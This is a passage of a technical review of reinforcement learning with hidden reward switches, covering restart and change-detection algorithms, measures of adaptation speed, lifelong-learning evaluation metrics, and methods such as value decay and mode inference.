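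Amiri and Magnússon prove convergence instead of a regret bound. They show that Q-learning converges to the best policy for an average of the modes, weighted by each mode's long-run share of the time. The same result holds for policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. When only the rewards switch, this happens because a policy that ignores the mode visits each state as often in one mode as in another, so only the average reward in each state matters.

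Such an agent can converge and still have linear regret. Suppose mode 1 of the two-lever machine is active two-thirds of the time. The left lever then averages 0.6 and the right one 0.4, so the agent settles on the left. It loses 0.2 per pull compared with the informed agent, or 2,000 over 10,000 pulls, and never adapts to a switch. Convergence is a useful guarantee for a learner with no memory of its recent rewards, but it doesn't show that the learner adapts quickly.

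### Restarts and change detection

In problems with many states, a common approach is to restart the learning algorithm from time to time, which clears out values learned under old rewards. RestartQ-UCB (Mao and colleagues) restarts on a fixed timetable calculated from the total change in rewards and transitions. Its regret bound also grows with the cube root of that total and with T^(2/3). *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) identifies two weaknesses: each restart erases everything the agent has learned, and restarts happen whether or not the agent needs them.

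They address the first weakness with partial restarts. RestartQ-UCB begins with very high value estimates, so the agent explores every action until experience lowers the estimates. In an episode of five steps with rewards of up to 1 per step, a full restart sets every first-step estimate to 5. Suppose the agent had learned a value of 1 for an action, and rewards can change by at most 0.75 in total. The true value is then at most 1.75, so a partial restart raises the estimate only to 1.75. The agent has less to unlearn, but it needs to know how much the rewards can change.

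With adaptive restarts, the agent decides when to restart by comparing the reward it expects with and without one. It tracks its total reward over three windows of episodes: the current one, the one in which it first learned, and its best so far. Suppose these totals are 60, 20 and 90, and ten windows remain. Without a restart, the agent expects 10 × 60 = 600. With one, it expects 20 while it relearns and 90 in each of the nine windows after that, for a total of 830, so it restarts. If only two windows remained, it would expect 120 without a restart and 110 with one, so it would not restart.

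Nonaka and colleagues also tried selective restarts, which adjust only some of the value estimates. In two test environments, their modifications reduced dynamic regret by 74 and 91 per cent compared with RestartQ-UCB. The researchers aim to keep the "spirit" of the original guarantee, which is weaker than proving that it still holds. Adaptive restarts also miss some changes, because an agent on the steady lever sees no fall in its reward when the other lever improves, so nothing prompts it to restart.

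*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026), a wrapper around an ordinary learning algorithm, deals with that blind spot by scheduling occasional probing episodes. In these episodes, it takes random actions and uses the results only to look for changes. It keeps a separate record of rewards for each action in each state at each step of an episode, and similar records of transitions. If it detects a change in any record, it restarts the learner and clears all the records.

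DARLING tests a record by checking every point at which it could be split in two. At each point, it compares how well two separate averages fit the data with how well a single average does, and it signals a change if the improvement exceeds a threshold. Suppose we apply the test to the left lever over 10,000 pulls, and the lever's record averages exactly 0.8 before a switch and 0.2 after it. The test then needs 28 results on each side of the switch, while the ideal observer needs three failures in a row. The ideal observer is faster because it knows the two modes and the switch probability. The test uses neither, so it needs more results to rule out chance.

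With S states, A actions, H steps per episode, T episodes and N switches, DARLING's regret grows as √(SAH³NT), apart from logarithmic factors. Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this growth in the worst case. DARLING doesn't need to know the number of switches, but its guarantee assumes that random actions reach every state at every step with at least some fixed probability. It also assumes that switches are far enough apart for the detector to collect enough data before and after each one. A constant switch probability violates this spacing assumption because some blocks are always very short.

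An earlier algorithm, Wei and Luo's MASTER, appeared to offer a similar guarantee without the spacing condition. It detects changes by checking whether the learner performs worse than theory allows in a fixed environment. Gerogiannis and colleagues report an error in the proof and believe it cannot be repaired. The proof treats certain random scheduling decisions as independent after conditioning on an event that those decisions influence. Gerogiannis and colleagues also calculate that MASTER's detector could not trigger before about 10¹⁹ episodes in their simplest tabular setting.

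They compared DARLING with MASTER and several restart methods over 50,000 episodes. In four of the five tabular environments, the abrupt switches changed only the rewards:

- In a combination lock, the agent picks one of two corridors and has to choose the correct action at every step. The ends of the corridors pay 1 and 0.25, and a switch swaps them.
- In a grid of four rooms, two goals pay 1 and 0.25, and a switch swaps them.
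- In a chain of five rooms, a nearby goal pays 0.1 and a distant one pays 1. After a switch they pay 1 and 0.6.
- In a forked river, the ends of two branches pay 1 and 0.95, and a switch swaps them.

DARLING collected the most reward in all four of these environments, at each of three switching rates. The river result is weak evidence about adaptation, because an agent that never changed branches would lose only 5 per cent of the final reward. An agent that failed to adapt would lose much more in the other three environments.

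Even there, it is unclear how much of the advantage came from detecting switches. Gerogiannis and colleagues write that they set the probing rate using the formula in their theorem. For the combination lock, with 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, that formula gives one probing episode in about 5,200, or ten in the whole run if DARLING never restarts. At the fastest switching rate, the rewards changed about 659 times, or once every 76 episodes on average. If the experiments used the formula as printed, DARLING could not have detected most of those switches. Gerogiannis and colleagues acknowledge that almost all their experiments violate the theorem's assumptions. Their comparison also leaves out DARLING's underlying learner without a detector, which would have shown how much the restarts contributed.

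## How adaptation speed is measured

A high total reward, like DARLING's, does not show that an agent adapts quickly, because the agent may be slow after every switch and make up for it by performing very well later in the block. To measure adaptation speed separately, researchers track the agent's reward at each step after a switch and summarize the resulting curve as a number, which they can do in several ways.

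### Seven measures

Let rₖ be the agent's average reward at the kth step after a switch, taken over many switches or runs. Let g be the informed agent's average reward in the new mode, and p the agent's own average reward just before the switch.

| Measure | Formula | Which agents score well |
|---|---|---|
| Initial drop | p − r₁ | agents whose old behaviour still works, and agents that earned little to begin with |
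| Recovery time | T, the number of steps before rₖ reaches θg | agents that soon reach a chosen share θ of the informed agent's reward |
| Transition loss | (g − r₁) + (g − r₂) + … + (g − r_T) | agents that recover quickly, or that still earn something while they recover |
| Final level | average of rₖ over the last steps of the block | agents that end up with a good policy, however long it takes |
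| Jumpstart | r₁ − f₁, where f₁ is an untrained agent's reward at its first step | agents whose earlier learning helps at once |
| Lifetime average reward | total reward ÷ number of steps | agents that suit this particular schedule |
| Trend in recovery time | slope d of the line Tᵢ ≈ c + d·i, where Tᵢ is the recovery time after switch i | agents that recover faster with each switch (d below 0) |

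On the two-lever machine, an agent on the better lever earns 0.8 per pull before a switch and 0.2 just after it, an initial drop of 0.6. An untrained agent picks a lever at random and earns 0.5, so the experienced agent's jumpstart is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. Any agent that was doing well before an unpredictable switch starts with this disadvantage, so a negative jumpstart here does not indicate poor adaptation. The agent that changes levers after three failures in a row needs 4.8 pulls on average to leave the bad lever, so its transition loss is about 4.8 × 0.6 = 2.9.

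The lifetime average equals the informed agent's average minus the dynamic regret per step. An agent's current return measures nearly the same thing, whereas global return also covers inactive tasks. Some experiments use their own measures, such as LoCA regret for reward changes that the agent sees in only one place, and set-shifting accuracy for language-model agents.

### Two agents that trade places

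Suppose the informed agent earns a reward of 1 per step. After each switch, agent X earns nothing for 100 steps and 0.8 per step from then on. Agent Y earns 0.5 per step for 400 steps and 1 from then on. Which agent adapts faster depends on the measure, because X reaches its final reward sooner but only Y matches the informed agent.

| Measure | Agent X | Agent Y | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial drop, after a long block | 0.8 | 0.5 | Y |
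| Recovery time to 50% of the informed level | 100 | 0 | Y |
| Recovery time to 75% | 100 | 400 | X |
| Recovery time to 90% | never | 400 | Y |
| Transition loss up to 75% | 100 | 200 | X |
| Final level, in a long block | 0.8 | 1 | Y |
| Total reward in a block of 200 steps | 80 | 100 | Y |
| Total reward in a block of 400 steps | 240 | 200 | X |
| Total reward in a block of 1,000 steps | 720 | 800 | Y |

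Changing the recovery threshold alone can reverse the ranking of X and Y. X recovers four times as fast as Y when the threshold is 75 per cent, but never recovers when it is 90 per cent.

Total reward changes sides twice. Y leads in very short blocks because it earns something from the start, and in long ones because it ends at a higher level. X leads when blocks last between about 267 and 600 steps. We can work out the upper limit from three of the measures. In a block of n steps, an agent that recovers after T steps and then stays at its final level loses

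transition loss + (n − T) × (g − final level).

For X, this is 100 + 0.2(n − 100). For Y, it is 200 regardless of block length. The two are equal at n = 600. Readers can therefore estimate the result for other block lengths from the recovery time, the transition loss and the final level, as long as the agent behaves the same way after a switch in long and short blocks. They can't do this from a lifetime average alone.

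### Measures from research on novelty

Several definitions come from research on novelty, meaning a sudden change in how an environment works. Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *NovGrid*, built a grid world for such tests. In one of them, a door that the yellow key used to open suddenly needs the blue key. They leave out changes to the reward function, but their four measures would work for hidden reward switches too:

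- Resilience is the trained agent's performance after the change, before it has learned anything new, minus a random agent's performance.
- One-shot adaptive performance is its performance after one further episode.
- Adaptive efficiency is the number of steps until its performance settles.
- Asymptotic adaptive performance is the level at which it settles, again relative to a random agent.

One test of the measures used a PPO agent in a 6 × 6 grid with two keys and one door, and changed the key after 500,000 steps. A random agent always earned 0 in this task. The PPO agent's resilience was 0.05 and its one-shot performance was 0.22. It took about 300,000 steps to settle at a reward of roughly 0.8.

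*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation that builds on NovGrid, defines resilience differently, as the agent's best performance before the change minus its unadapted performance after it. A high value is therefore bad under this definition, though it was good under the old one. An agent that falls from 0.9 to 0.05, in a task where a random agent earns 0, has a resilience of 0.05 by the old definition and 0.85 by the new one.

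Other test environments use similar sets of measures. *NovelGym* (2024) measures performance before the change, the immediate drop, the time to adapt and the final level. It also compares how long the agent takes to solve the task before the change and after adapting. *NovPhy* (2023), a test of physical reasoning, combines the final success rate with the area under the success curve, because the final rate doesn't show how quickly the agent reached it.

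A comparison of eleven exploration methods, *Is Exploration All You Need?* (2024), shows why one number can mislead. It defines adaptive efficiency as the number of steps until an agent reaches 95 per cent of maximum performance on the changed task. Its researchers noticed early on that many of the best agents by such measures had done badly before the change, or had never learned the original task. They suggest that a network which hasn't fully settled on one task is easier to retrain. (In a walking-robot task they found the opposite, with better agents before the change also doing better after it.) To stop weak agents from winning, they designed a combined score:

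Tr-AUC = ½ × (final performance before the change + average performance after it).

This measure also has a weakness, because it gives the same score of 0.5 to an agent that scores 1 before the change and 0 after it as to an agent that scores 0.5 throughout.

The dissertation reports both adaptive efficiency and Tr-AUC for five changes, and the two measures sometimes rank methods differently. In a maze where harmless lava becomes deadly, the exploration method RE3 adapted fastest, in 0.9 million steps compared with 2.6 million for plain PPO, but its Tr-AUC was lower than PPO's, at 0.68 against 0.74. Adaptive efficiency includes only runs that learned both the old and the new task, while Tr-AUC includes every run that learned the old one. A method that adapts quickly in some runs and fails in the rest can therefore still score well on adaptive efficiency.

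In the reverse change, deadly lava becomes safe and opens a shorter route. The exploration methods ICM and GIRL didn't consistently find this shortcut, but they tied for the best adaptation time, 20,500 steps with no variation between runs. DIAYN, which did find it, took 58,000 steps. Presumably, an agent that ignored the shortcut kept performing at its old level and so counted as having adapted immediately. The same can happen when a hidden reward switch improves an option the agent isn't using. Measuring against the informed agent avoids this problem, because the informed agent's reward rises when the better option appears.

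### The Performance Recovery metric

Lifelong Learning Machines, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA started in 2018, tried to measure the trend in recovery time. Five teams built learning systems for simulated household robots, drones, road vehicles, open-world exploration and the strategy game StarCraft II. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) describes how the programme tried to evaluate all the systems with the same metrics.

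One of these was Performance Recovery. The evaluators computed it in two stages:

1. After each drop in performance, they counted the learning experiences that the system needed to get back to its earlier level. A learning experience is the smallest unit from which the system can learn, such as one complete drive.
2. They fitted a line to these recovery times over the system's lifetime and took its slope.

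A system that was learning to adapt would recover faster and faster, so its slope would be negative.

The recovery-time metric failed in practice. Some systems never returned to their earlier level of performance, so they had no recovery time to measure. Performance also varied so much from one experience to the next that it was hard to tell when a system had recovered, and it was unclear which earlier level to use for comparison. The evaluators considered a statistical test designed for such noisy results, but it needed too much computation.

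Estimating a slope also requires many switches. Suppose an agent's recovery time starts at 100 steps and falls by 4 with each switch, and each measurement varies randomly by about 20 steps either way. After five switches, the standard error of the slope is about 6, which is larger than the trend. After twenty, it is 0.8, and the improvement is clear. Few of the programme's experiments could have included that many switches, because even its most repetitive task order returned to each version of a task only twice.

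Baker and colleagues advise against metrics that assume an idealised learning curve, in which performance rises, levels off, drops and recovers. They recommend simple formulas, especially for noisy rewards, and warn about "second order metrics" such as Performance Recovery, which are computed from other noisy estimates. They also suggest setting a performance threshold for each environment, to check whether a system has learned the task at all before interpreting its other scores. Despite their warning, they hoped to reformulate Performance Recovery, and *Design Principles for Lifelong Learning AI Accelerators* (2023) still lists the time to recover after a change of task among the measures for lifelong learning.

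When an agent sometimes fails to recover before the next switch, experimenters can average the reward over a fixed number of steps after each switch, such as the first 100. This average can be calculated whether or not the agent recovers, and it does not require deciding when recovery happened. Experimenters who report recovery times should include the failures as "longer than the block", because omitting them makes agents that often fail look faster than they are.

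### The five metrics that remained

The programme kept five metrics. Three use test periods between the training blocks, during which the system cannot update its weights. The other two compare the system with a single-task expert, a learner that trains on only one task.

| Metric | How it is computed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | test score on a task at later tests − score just after the latest training on it | 0 |
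| Forward transfer | test score on a task not yet learned, after learning another task ÷ score before | 1 |
| Backward transfer | test score on a task already learned, after learning another task ÷ score before | 1 |
| Relative performance | total score during training ÷ the expert's total over the same amount of training | 1 |
| Sample efficiency | (peak level ÷ expert's peak level) × (expert's time to peak ÷ time to peak) | 1 |

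A system demonstrates lifelong learning on a metric if it scores above the threshold. None of the five metrics tracks recovery from an individual reward switch. Forward transfer is a kind of jumpstart, and relative performance is close to a lifetime average.

Two of these metrics can give opposite results for agents X and Y. If Y is the expert and X is the system under test, X's sample efficiency is (0.8 ÷ 1) × (400 ÷ 100) = 3.2, far above the threshold, but its relative performance over 1,000 steps is 720 ÷ 800 = 0.9, below the threshold.

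Evaluators also varied the order of tasks. In the condensed order, each version of a task appears in one long training block. In the dispersed order, the system gets the same total experience in blocks about a third as long, cycling through all the task versions three times in a new random order each time. The dispersed order is closer to an experiment with recurring modes, and it is the only one of the two in which evaluators can measure whether a system recovers faster when a task returns.

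A change that improves one metric can worsen another. One team's driving system had a component that protected old knowledge by making the network's weights harder to change. When the team cut the component's strength to a tenth in the dispersed order, performance maintenance rose from −2.73 to 0.26 and relative performance rose by about 30 per cent, but sample efficiency fell by about half. Across the whole programme, forward transfer passed its threshold in 13 of 18 system configurations, while performance maintenance passed in only 3.

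The programme's tasks mostly differed in much more than their rewards. *L2Explorer* (Johnson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) describes an exploration environment that comes closer to the two-lever machine. In one of its tasks, the agent must select the right object, and the experimenter can change the probability that each object gives a reward. The published results for this environment come from other tasks and were very noisy, with a performance maintenance of −4 and a standard deviation of 11.

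### Choices that can decide the result

Performance Recovery used each system's own earlier level as the reference, which favours weak agents. On the two-lever machine, an agent that picks levers by coin toss earns 0.5 in both modes. Its reward never drops, so it always counts as recovering instantly. Agent Y benefits in the same way in blocks of 200 steps, where it earns 0.5 both before and after every switch.

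An agent may also be unable to regain its earlier reward after a switch. In the variant with one steady lever, the informed agent earns 0.8 in mode 1 but only 0.5 in mode 2, so even an agent that adapts perfectly to mode 2 earns less than before. The informed agent's reward in the new mode is a better reference. Baker and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, and found that relative performance, which uses an outside comparison, was the most robust of their metrics.

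**Smoothing.** To reduce noise, researchers often plot a running average of recent rewards, but this can hide a switch. Suppose the three-failure agent spends five pulls on the bad lever after a switch, and the running average covers 20 pulls. The average falls only to about (15 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2) ÷ 20 = 0.65. It stays above 0.6, which is 75 per cent of the informed agent's reward, so the graph shows no failure to recover from. It is better to average across many switches, using the rewards at the same number of steps after each. Because the experimenter knows the true payout probabilities, they can also score each pull by the probability of the lever chosen, which removes the luck of individual payouts.

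Averaging recovery time over switches can hide a decline in adaptation speed. Suppose one agent takes 300 steps to recover from each of ten switches, while another takes 30 steps after the first switch and 60 steps longer each time after that, reaching 570 after the tenth. Both average 300 steps, but the second agent is rapidly losing its ability to adapt, as we would expect from loss of plasticity. Plotting recovery time or early reward against switch number shows the decline, even when there are too few switches to estimate its slope precisely.

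Most learning algorithms have settings, such as the step size, that the experimenter chooses by trial. If the trials cover the agent's whole lifetime, the chosen settings contain information about the schedule of reward switches. For example, the sliding-window method works best with a shorter window when switches are more frequent, so choosing the window that performs best on the full run gives the agent information about how often the rewards will change.

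Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, propose tuning an agent's settings on only the first k per cent of the experiment's data. They tested DQN and soft actor-critic this way in various changing environments. The agents generally performed poorly, but several methods designed to preserve a network's ability to learn did surprisingly well. The choice of k matters when rewards switch. If the rewards change every 250,000 steps in a run of a million, the first 10 per cent contains no switch, so tuning on it selects settings that suit a fixed task. This is a fair test of how an agent copes with a change its designer didn't foresee, but it is harsh on an agent meant for a known rate of change.

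Results in reinforcement learning vary widely between runs of the same algorithm. Baker and colleagues recommend at least 11 runs, and add that this is probably too few. By their calculation, 11 runs are enough to detect an error of one standard deviation in the average. Detecting an error half that size would take about four times as many. If results follow a bell curve, the 95 per cent confidence interval from three runs extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the average, which is wide enough to hide most differences between algorithms.

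### Adjustment speed as a safety constraint

Slow adaptation can be dangerous as well as costly. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes that an agent should act more cautiously whenever it expects a change too large for it to recover from in time. The method has four steps:

1. A neural network condenses the agent's recent states and actions into a list of numbers that describes current conditions, such as the traffic around a car.
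2. Another network forecasts that list ten updates ahead. The distance between the current list and the forecast is A, the amount of adaptation that the agent will need.
3. The method divides A by C, the agent's recovery capacity.
4. If the ratio is above 1, the method lowers the level of risk it allows. A "shield" replaces any action above that level with a safer one. The method can also penalise risky actions during training.

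Tomashevskiy calibrates C using earlier changes after which the agent's rate of safety violations stayed below a chosen limit for 1,000 steps. C is a high quantile of the sizes of these changes, a value that most of them do not exceed.

This calculation ignores the changes from which the agent did not recover, so it can overestimate the agent's capacity. Suppose the agent recovers from all 60 changes of size 1 but only 40 of 100 changes of size 3. The 90 per cent quantile of the 100 recoveries is then 3, so the method would treat changes of size 3 as safe, although the agent failed to recover from most of them. A safer method would be to estimate the chance of recovery at each size and set C where that chance becomes too low.

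The test used a driving simulation with merging traffic. Traffic density, the speed and aggressiveness of other drivers, and the noise in the car's observations all changed between regimes. Every version of the agent used DQN and trained for 20,000 steps, in ten runs. A violation was a collision or a dangerously small gap. The early rate covers the first 1,000 steps after each switch, and the late rate covers steps 3,000 to 5,000. The peak rate is the highest over any 1,000 steps. The table gives each as a percentage of steps, with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

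| Agent | Early | Peak | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 6.9 ± 0.7 | 8.4 ± 0.4 | 7.0 ± 0.5 |
| With training penalty only | 5.6 ± 2.2 | 4.2 ± 2.7 | 6.0 ± 0.5 |
| With shield only | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 3.4 ± 1.7 | 3.1 ± 0.6 |
| With both | 4.4 ± 1.0 | 5.4 ± 1.0 | 4.0 ± 0.3 |

The full method had the lowest early rate, 36 per cent below that of plain DQN. But its interval overlaps with that of the shield alone, which did better on the other two measures.

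Two of the rows conflict with the paper's own formulas. The early rate is an average over periods of 1,000 steps, and the peak rate is the maximum over all such periods, so the peak can't be lower than the early rate. But the agent with only the shield has a peak of 3.4 and an early rate of 5.1, and the peak is also lower for the agent with only the training penalty. At least some of the figures must have been calculated differently, which makes the comparison hard to trust.

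The experiment also provides little evidence about recovery. The traffic regime changed with probability 0.5 at every step, so a regime lasted two steps on average, and each "early" period contained about 500 further switches. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the measures don't describe recovery from an isolated switch. In additional tests with slower switching, the full method still had a lower early rate than plain DQN, but even in the slowest test, regimes lasted only 100 steps on average.

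Tomashevskiy also notes that the paper tests only one environment and does not fully analyze how well the agents drove. A car can avoid many violations by making little progress, so we would need its ordinary rewards to know how much the added safety reduced driving performance.

The method would need a further change to handle hidden reward switches. It describes current conditions using states and actions but not rewards, so it could not detect a switch that changed only the rewards and would not become more cautious in response.

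## Relearning after a switch or remembering the mode

A recovery curve shows how long an agent takes to adapt, but not how it adapts. Suppose two agents each need 20 pulls to abandon a lever whose reward has dropped. One slowly overwrites its value estimates, while the other remembers both modes and waits for enough evidence that the mode has changed. Their curves may look the same, but the first agent has to relearn its estimates whenever an old mode returns.

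### Stale estimates

Take a value learner on the two-lever machine with a step size of 0.1. It picks a lever at random on 10 per cent of pulls, so it tries the worse-looking lever on 5 per cent. After a long spell in mode 1, its estimates are 0.8 for the left lever and 0.2 for the right. Then the levers swap payouts. If we average out luck, its estimates n pulls later are

left: 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.905ⁿ

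right: 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.995ⁿ

Each pull removes 9.5 per cent (0.95 × 0.1) of the remaining error in the left estimate, but only 0.5 per cent (0.05 × 0.1) in the right estimate.

| Pulls since the switch | Left estimate | Right estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| 23 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

The agent changes levers after about 22 pulls, compared with 4.8 for the agent that leaves after three failures in a row. Nearly all of the change during those pulls is in the left estimate. The right estimate still reflects the previous mode because the agent rarely tries that lever. If the right estimate had been 0.5, the agent would have changed levers after 7 pulls.

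Tripling the step size to 0.3 also cuts the 22 pulls to about 7, but it nearly doubles the random swings in the estimates, so the agent leaves good levers more often.

### Outdated experience in the replay buffer

A replay buffer also keeps old information. Suppose a network's estimate for each lever matches that lever's average reward in the buffer, and a fraction f of the buffer dates from after the switch. The left estimate is then 0.8 − 0.6f and the right one 0.2 + 0.6f. The agent prefers the right lever only once more than half of the buffer is new, which takes just over 5,000 pulls if the buffer holds 10,000.

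Denker and Gepperth, in *Reward-Incremental Reinforcement Learning*, measured this lag with a simulated robot and coloured cubes. In one task the robot should approach a red cube without touching it. In a later task it should push a red cube that looks exactly the same. Each task lasts 5,000 steps, and the best possible score under the new rule is about 18, of which 10 comes from the push. Straight after training on the new rule, a version of DQN scored as follows:

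| Buffer size | Score under the new rule |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17.1 |
| 5,000 | 17.3 |
| 15,000 | 12.9 |
| 50,000 | 8.7 |

With the largest buffer, the robot earned about what it would get by following the old rule, which was to approach the cube without pushing it. These results are averages of only three runs. The training program also used the known start of each task to raise exploration, so a hidden switch would probably have been harder. Denker and Gepperth propose a method that needs no large buffer, but the 15 scores they print for it are identical to those for DQN with the three smaller buffers, so the scores can't be evidence for the method.

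*Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Steinparz, Schmied et al., 2022) compares DQN with PPO in a grid world where green items give a reward of +1 and red items −1, until the rewards invert. PPO handled the inversions fairly well, though abrupt and frequent ones hurt its performance. DQN failed under every schedule tested. PPO has an advantage here because it has no replay buffer.

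When the inversions were a million steps apart, DQN recovered with a smaller buffer combined with restarting exploration at the switch. The restart helps because standard DQN explores less and less as training goes on, but timing it correctly requires knowing when the rewards change. Steinparz and colleagues also tried replaying surprising experiences more often, which doesn't require knowing this, but it rarely helped after a change.

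### Forgetting and surprise

Researchers who model rodents' choices use a rule that tackles stale estimates directly. The learner updates the option it has just tried in the usual way, and moves its estimates for all the other options a little towards a baseline b:

Q ← (1 − η)Q + ηb.

Here η is the forgetting rate. On the two-lever machine, with η = 0.1 and b = 0.5, the neglected right lever's estimate stays near 0.49 throughout mode 1. After a switch, the agent changes levers in about 7 pulls instead of 22. It is also more easily misled, leaving a good lever after five unrewarded pulls in a row instead of fourteen.

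Many of the rodent models use a baseline of b = 0, which would work badly here. The right lever's estimate would fall to 0.01 in mode 1 and rise only to 0.04 after a switch, so on average it would never overtake the left lever's estimate, which levels off at 0.19.

*Space-Sampled Value Decay* (Störck, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule to neural networks. When there are many states, most stale values belong to states the agent no longer visits. The method therefore picks states at random from the whole state space and trains the network to move their values towards the baseline. It doesn't need to detect a change.

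They tested value decay in six changing environments, with ten runs in each. In three of them, only the rewards change. One of these is ChooseBox, where the agent has to pick up the right one of two boxes. The right box gives a reward of 10 at the start of an episode, falling to 1 by the end, and the wrong box gives a penalty of the same size. The boxes swap roles three times in two million steps without changing appearance. DQN with value decay averaged a reward of 1.6 per episode over all of training, compared with 0.7 for plain DQN and 0.1 for PPO. All three averages are far below 10, so even the best agent spent much of its training without a good policy.

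The other two are versions of a task in which a spacecraft must land on one of two pads, and the target changes about eight times in a million steps. In the version with four possible actions, value decay raised DQN's average from −281 to 14, but PPO reached 24 with no special mechanism. In the version with continuous engine control, value decay raised soft actor-critic's average from −26 to about 0, about the same as PPO. The switch is also easier to notice in both versions, because the spacecraft receives rewards during its descent that depend on the target's location.

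Value decay had the best average rank over all six environments, but its narrow lead over PPO was not statistically significant. When Störck and colleagues ran the environments without any changes, value decay still beat the ordinary algorithms in all of them except ChooseBox, where the two performed equally well. Some of its advantage in the other environments therefore doesn't come from adapting to changes, so ChooseBox is the best evidence that it helps after a reward switch. The method also needs a way to generate realistic states, which was easy in ChooseBox, with its 2,016 possible arrangements, but is hard when the agent sees camera images.

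Steinparz and colleagues take the opposite approach and pay the agent for being surprised. Their agent learns a model that predicts each reward, r̂, and receives a bonus based on the model's error:

½(r̂ − r)².

After a switch, the model's predictions are wrong, so the bonus draws the agent to whatever has changed until the predictions are accurate again. This makes sense in a large world with many objects to re-examine. It would backfire on the two-lever machine, because when the left lever goes bad, its average bonus rises from 0.08 to 0.26, which makes the agent more inclined to keep pulling it.

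In their grid world, the model's error rose clearly at each reward inversion, so the error can be used to detect changes. But their main demonstration of the bonus changed the colours or orientation of what the agent saw. In those runs, they set the weight of the reward error to zero and relied on a similar bonus for mispredicted observations. The evidence that the bonus speeds up recovery from hidden reward switches is therefore much weaker than the evidence that the error detects them.

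### Inferring the mode

An agent can skip relearning if its inputs or its memory distinguish the modes. The simplest such memory is a reward trace, a running average of recent rewards that the network receives as an extra input:

z ← 0.9z + 0.1r.

On the two-lever machine, a trace near 0.8 suggests the current lever is the good one. After a switch, the trace falls to 0.5 in about 7 pulls on average, and the network can respond without changing its weights. But the trace stays low for a while after the agent changes levers, because it doesn't record which lever each reward came from. An agent that relied on the trace alone might change straight back. A recurrent network can learn to keep better records, but unlike the trace, it needs training to do so.

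Other methods represent the mode explicitly. Da Silva and colleagues published an early context-detection method in 2006. A later method that Steinparz and colleagues describe learns several models of the environment's dynamics, uses them to calculate whether conditions have changed, and keeps a separate policy for each context. To handle a hidden reward switch, it would also need models of the rewards.

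LILAC, the method that Xie, Harrison and Finn introduce in *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity*, encodes the mode as a short list of numbers, z, so it isn't limited to a fixed set of modes. It assumes that the mode changes only between episodes, and works as follows:

1. After each episode, one network condenses the states, actions and rewards into z.
2. Another network has to reconstruct the rewards and movements of that episode with the help of z. This forces z to record what sets the episode apart from others.
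3. A recurrent network predicts the next episode's z from the earlier ones.
4. The policy receives the predicted z as an input throughout the next episode.

In one test, a robot arm has to reach an invisible target that moves half a radian per episode around a circle of radius 0.1. The reward is minus the distance to the target, so only the rewards change between episodes. Soft actor-critic, which mixes experience from all the targets in one buffer, settled on an average behaviour. The best average behaviour is to go to the centre of the circle, which is 0.1 from every target. Going to the previous episode's target would miss by only about 0.05. LILAC performed about equally well whether the target moved 0.2 or 0.8 radians per episode, which suggests that it had learned to predict the movement, though each result rests on three runs.

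LILAC's strength is therefore in anticipating changes. It doesn't revise z during an episode, so if the target jumped at random, it would act on a wrong prediction throughout each episode.

*Adaptive World Models* adds task inference to Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of the environment and trains its policy inside that model. The modified agent infers the task from a continually updated set of recent observations, actions and rewards, so it can react to a change in reward within an episode. The tests used a simulated cheetah whose target speed kept changing, and robots that had to switch between skills such as standing, running and flipping. Plain Dreamer failed in every test with changing rewards, while the version with task inference largely adapted.

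They present this as a reason to represent the task separately in the hidden state, but there is a simpler explanation for much of the difference. The new version takes past rewards as input, and no agent can detect a hidden reward switch without them. Plain Dreamer predicts rewards but updates its hidden state only from observations and actions. A fairer comparison would also give plain Dreamer its past rewards.

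### Relearning and memory in Forager

The grid world Forager allows a comparison of relearning and memory on the same hidden reward switch. In the main switching experiment, Tang and colleagues divide the world into a top and a bottom region, both with purple and orange mushrooms. The agent sees only the 9 × 9 squares around it, and the mushrooms look the same in both regions. Walls provide some clues to its location. Every 250,000 steps, the rewards change:

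| Mushroom | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, purple | +4 | −14 | −5 |
| Top, orange | −2 | −8 | −5 |
| Bottom, purple | −8 | −2 | −5 |
| Bottom, orange | −14 | +4 | −5 |

In mode 1, the agent should stay in the top region and eat purple mushrooms. In mode 2, it should move to the bottom region and eat orange ones. Every kind of mushroom averages −5 over the two modes, so the best fixed rule that ignores the mode is to eat nothing and earn 0. An agent that spends equal time in both modes and earns a positive average reward must be adapting in some way.

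In principle, an agent that knows the reward table can identify both the region and the mode from one mushroom, because the four possible rewards for each colour are all different. For example, a purple mushroom with a reward of −14 can only come from the top region in mode 2. After a switch, such an agent would eat one bad mushroom, then walk to the other region and continue eating there. If it could also count to 250,000, it could predict the switch and avoid the bad mushroom too. The hard part is learning the table, and then remembering the last mushroom while walking to the other region.

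Tang and colleagues tuned every agent on the first million steps, which contain three switches, and then did 30 runs of ten million steps with each. Their benchmark is a search program with access to the position and current reward of every mushroom. This is much more information than the mode alone, so the gap between the program's reward and an agent's also reflects the agent's limited view of its surroundings. The results are graphs without printed values, so readers can rank the agents but can't calculate exact differences. On the graph's scale, even the search program earns less than 1.6 per step, or at most one good mushroom every two and a half steps.

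DQN did better than PPO, though both fell well short of the search program. Steinparz and colleagues found the opposite ranking, and the settings may explain the difference. The Forager version of DQN keeps only its last 1,000 steps, so all its outdated experience is gone within 0.4 per cent of a block. It also continues to choose at random on 10 per cent of steps. DQN's failure in the earlier study may be due more to its large buffer and declining exploration than to value learning in general.

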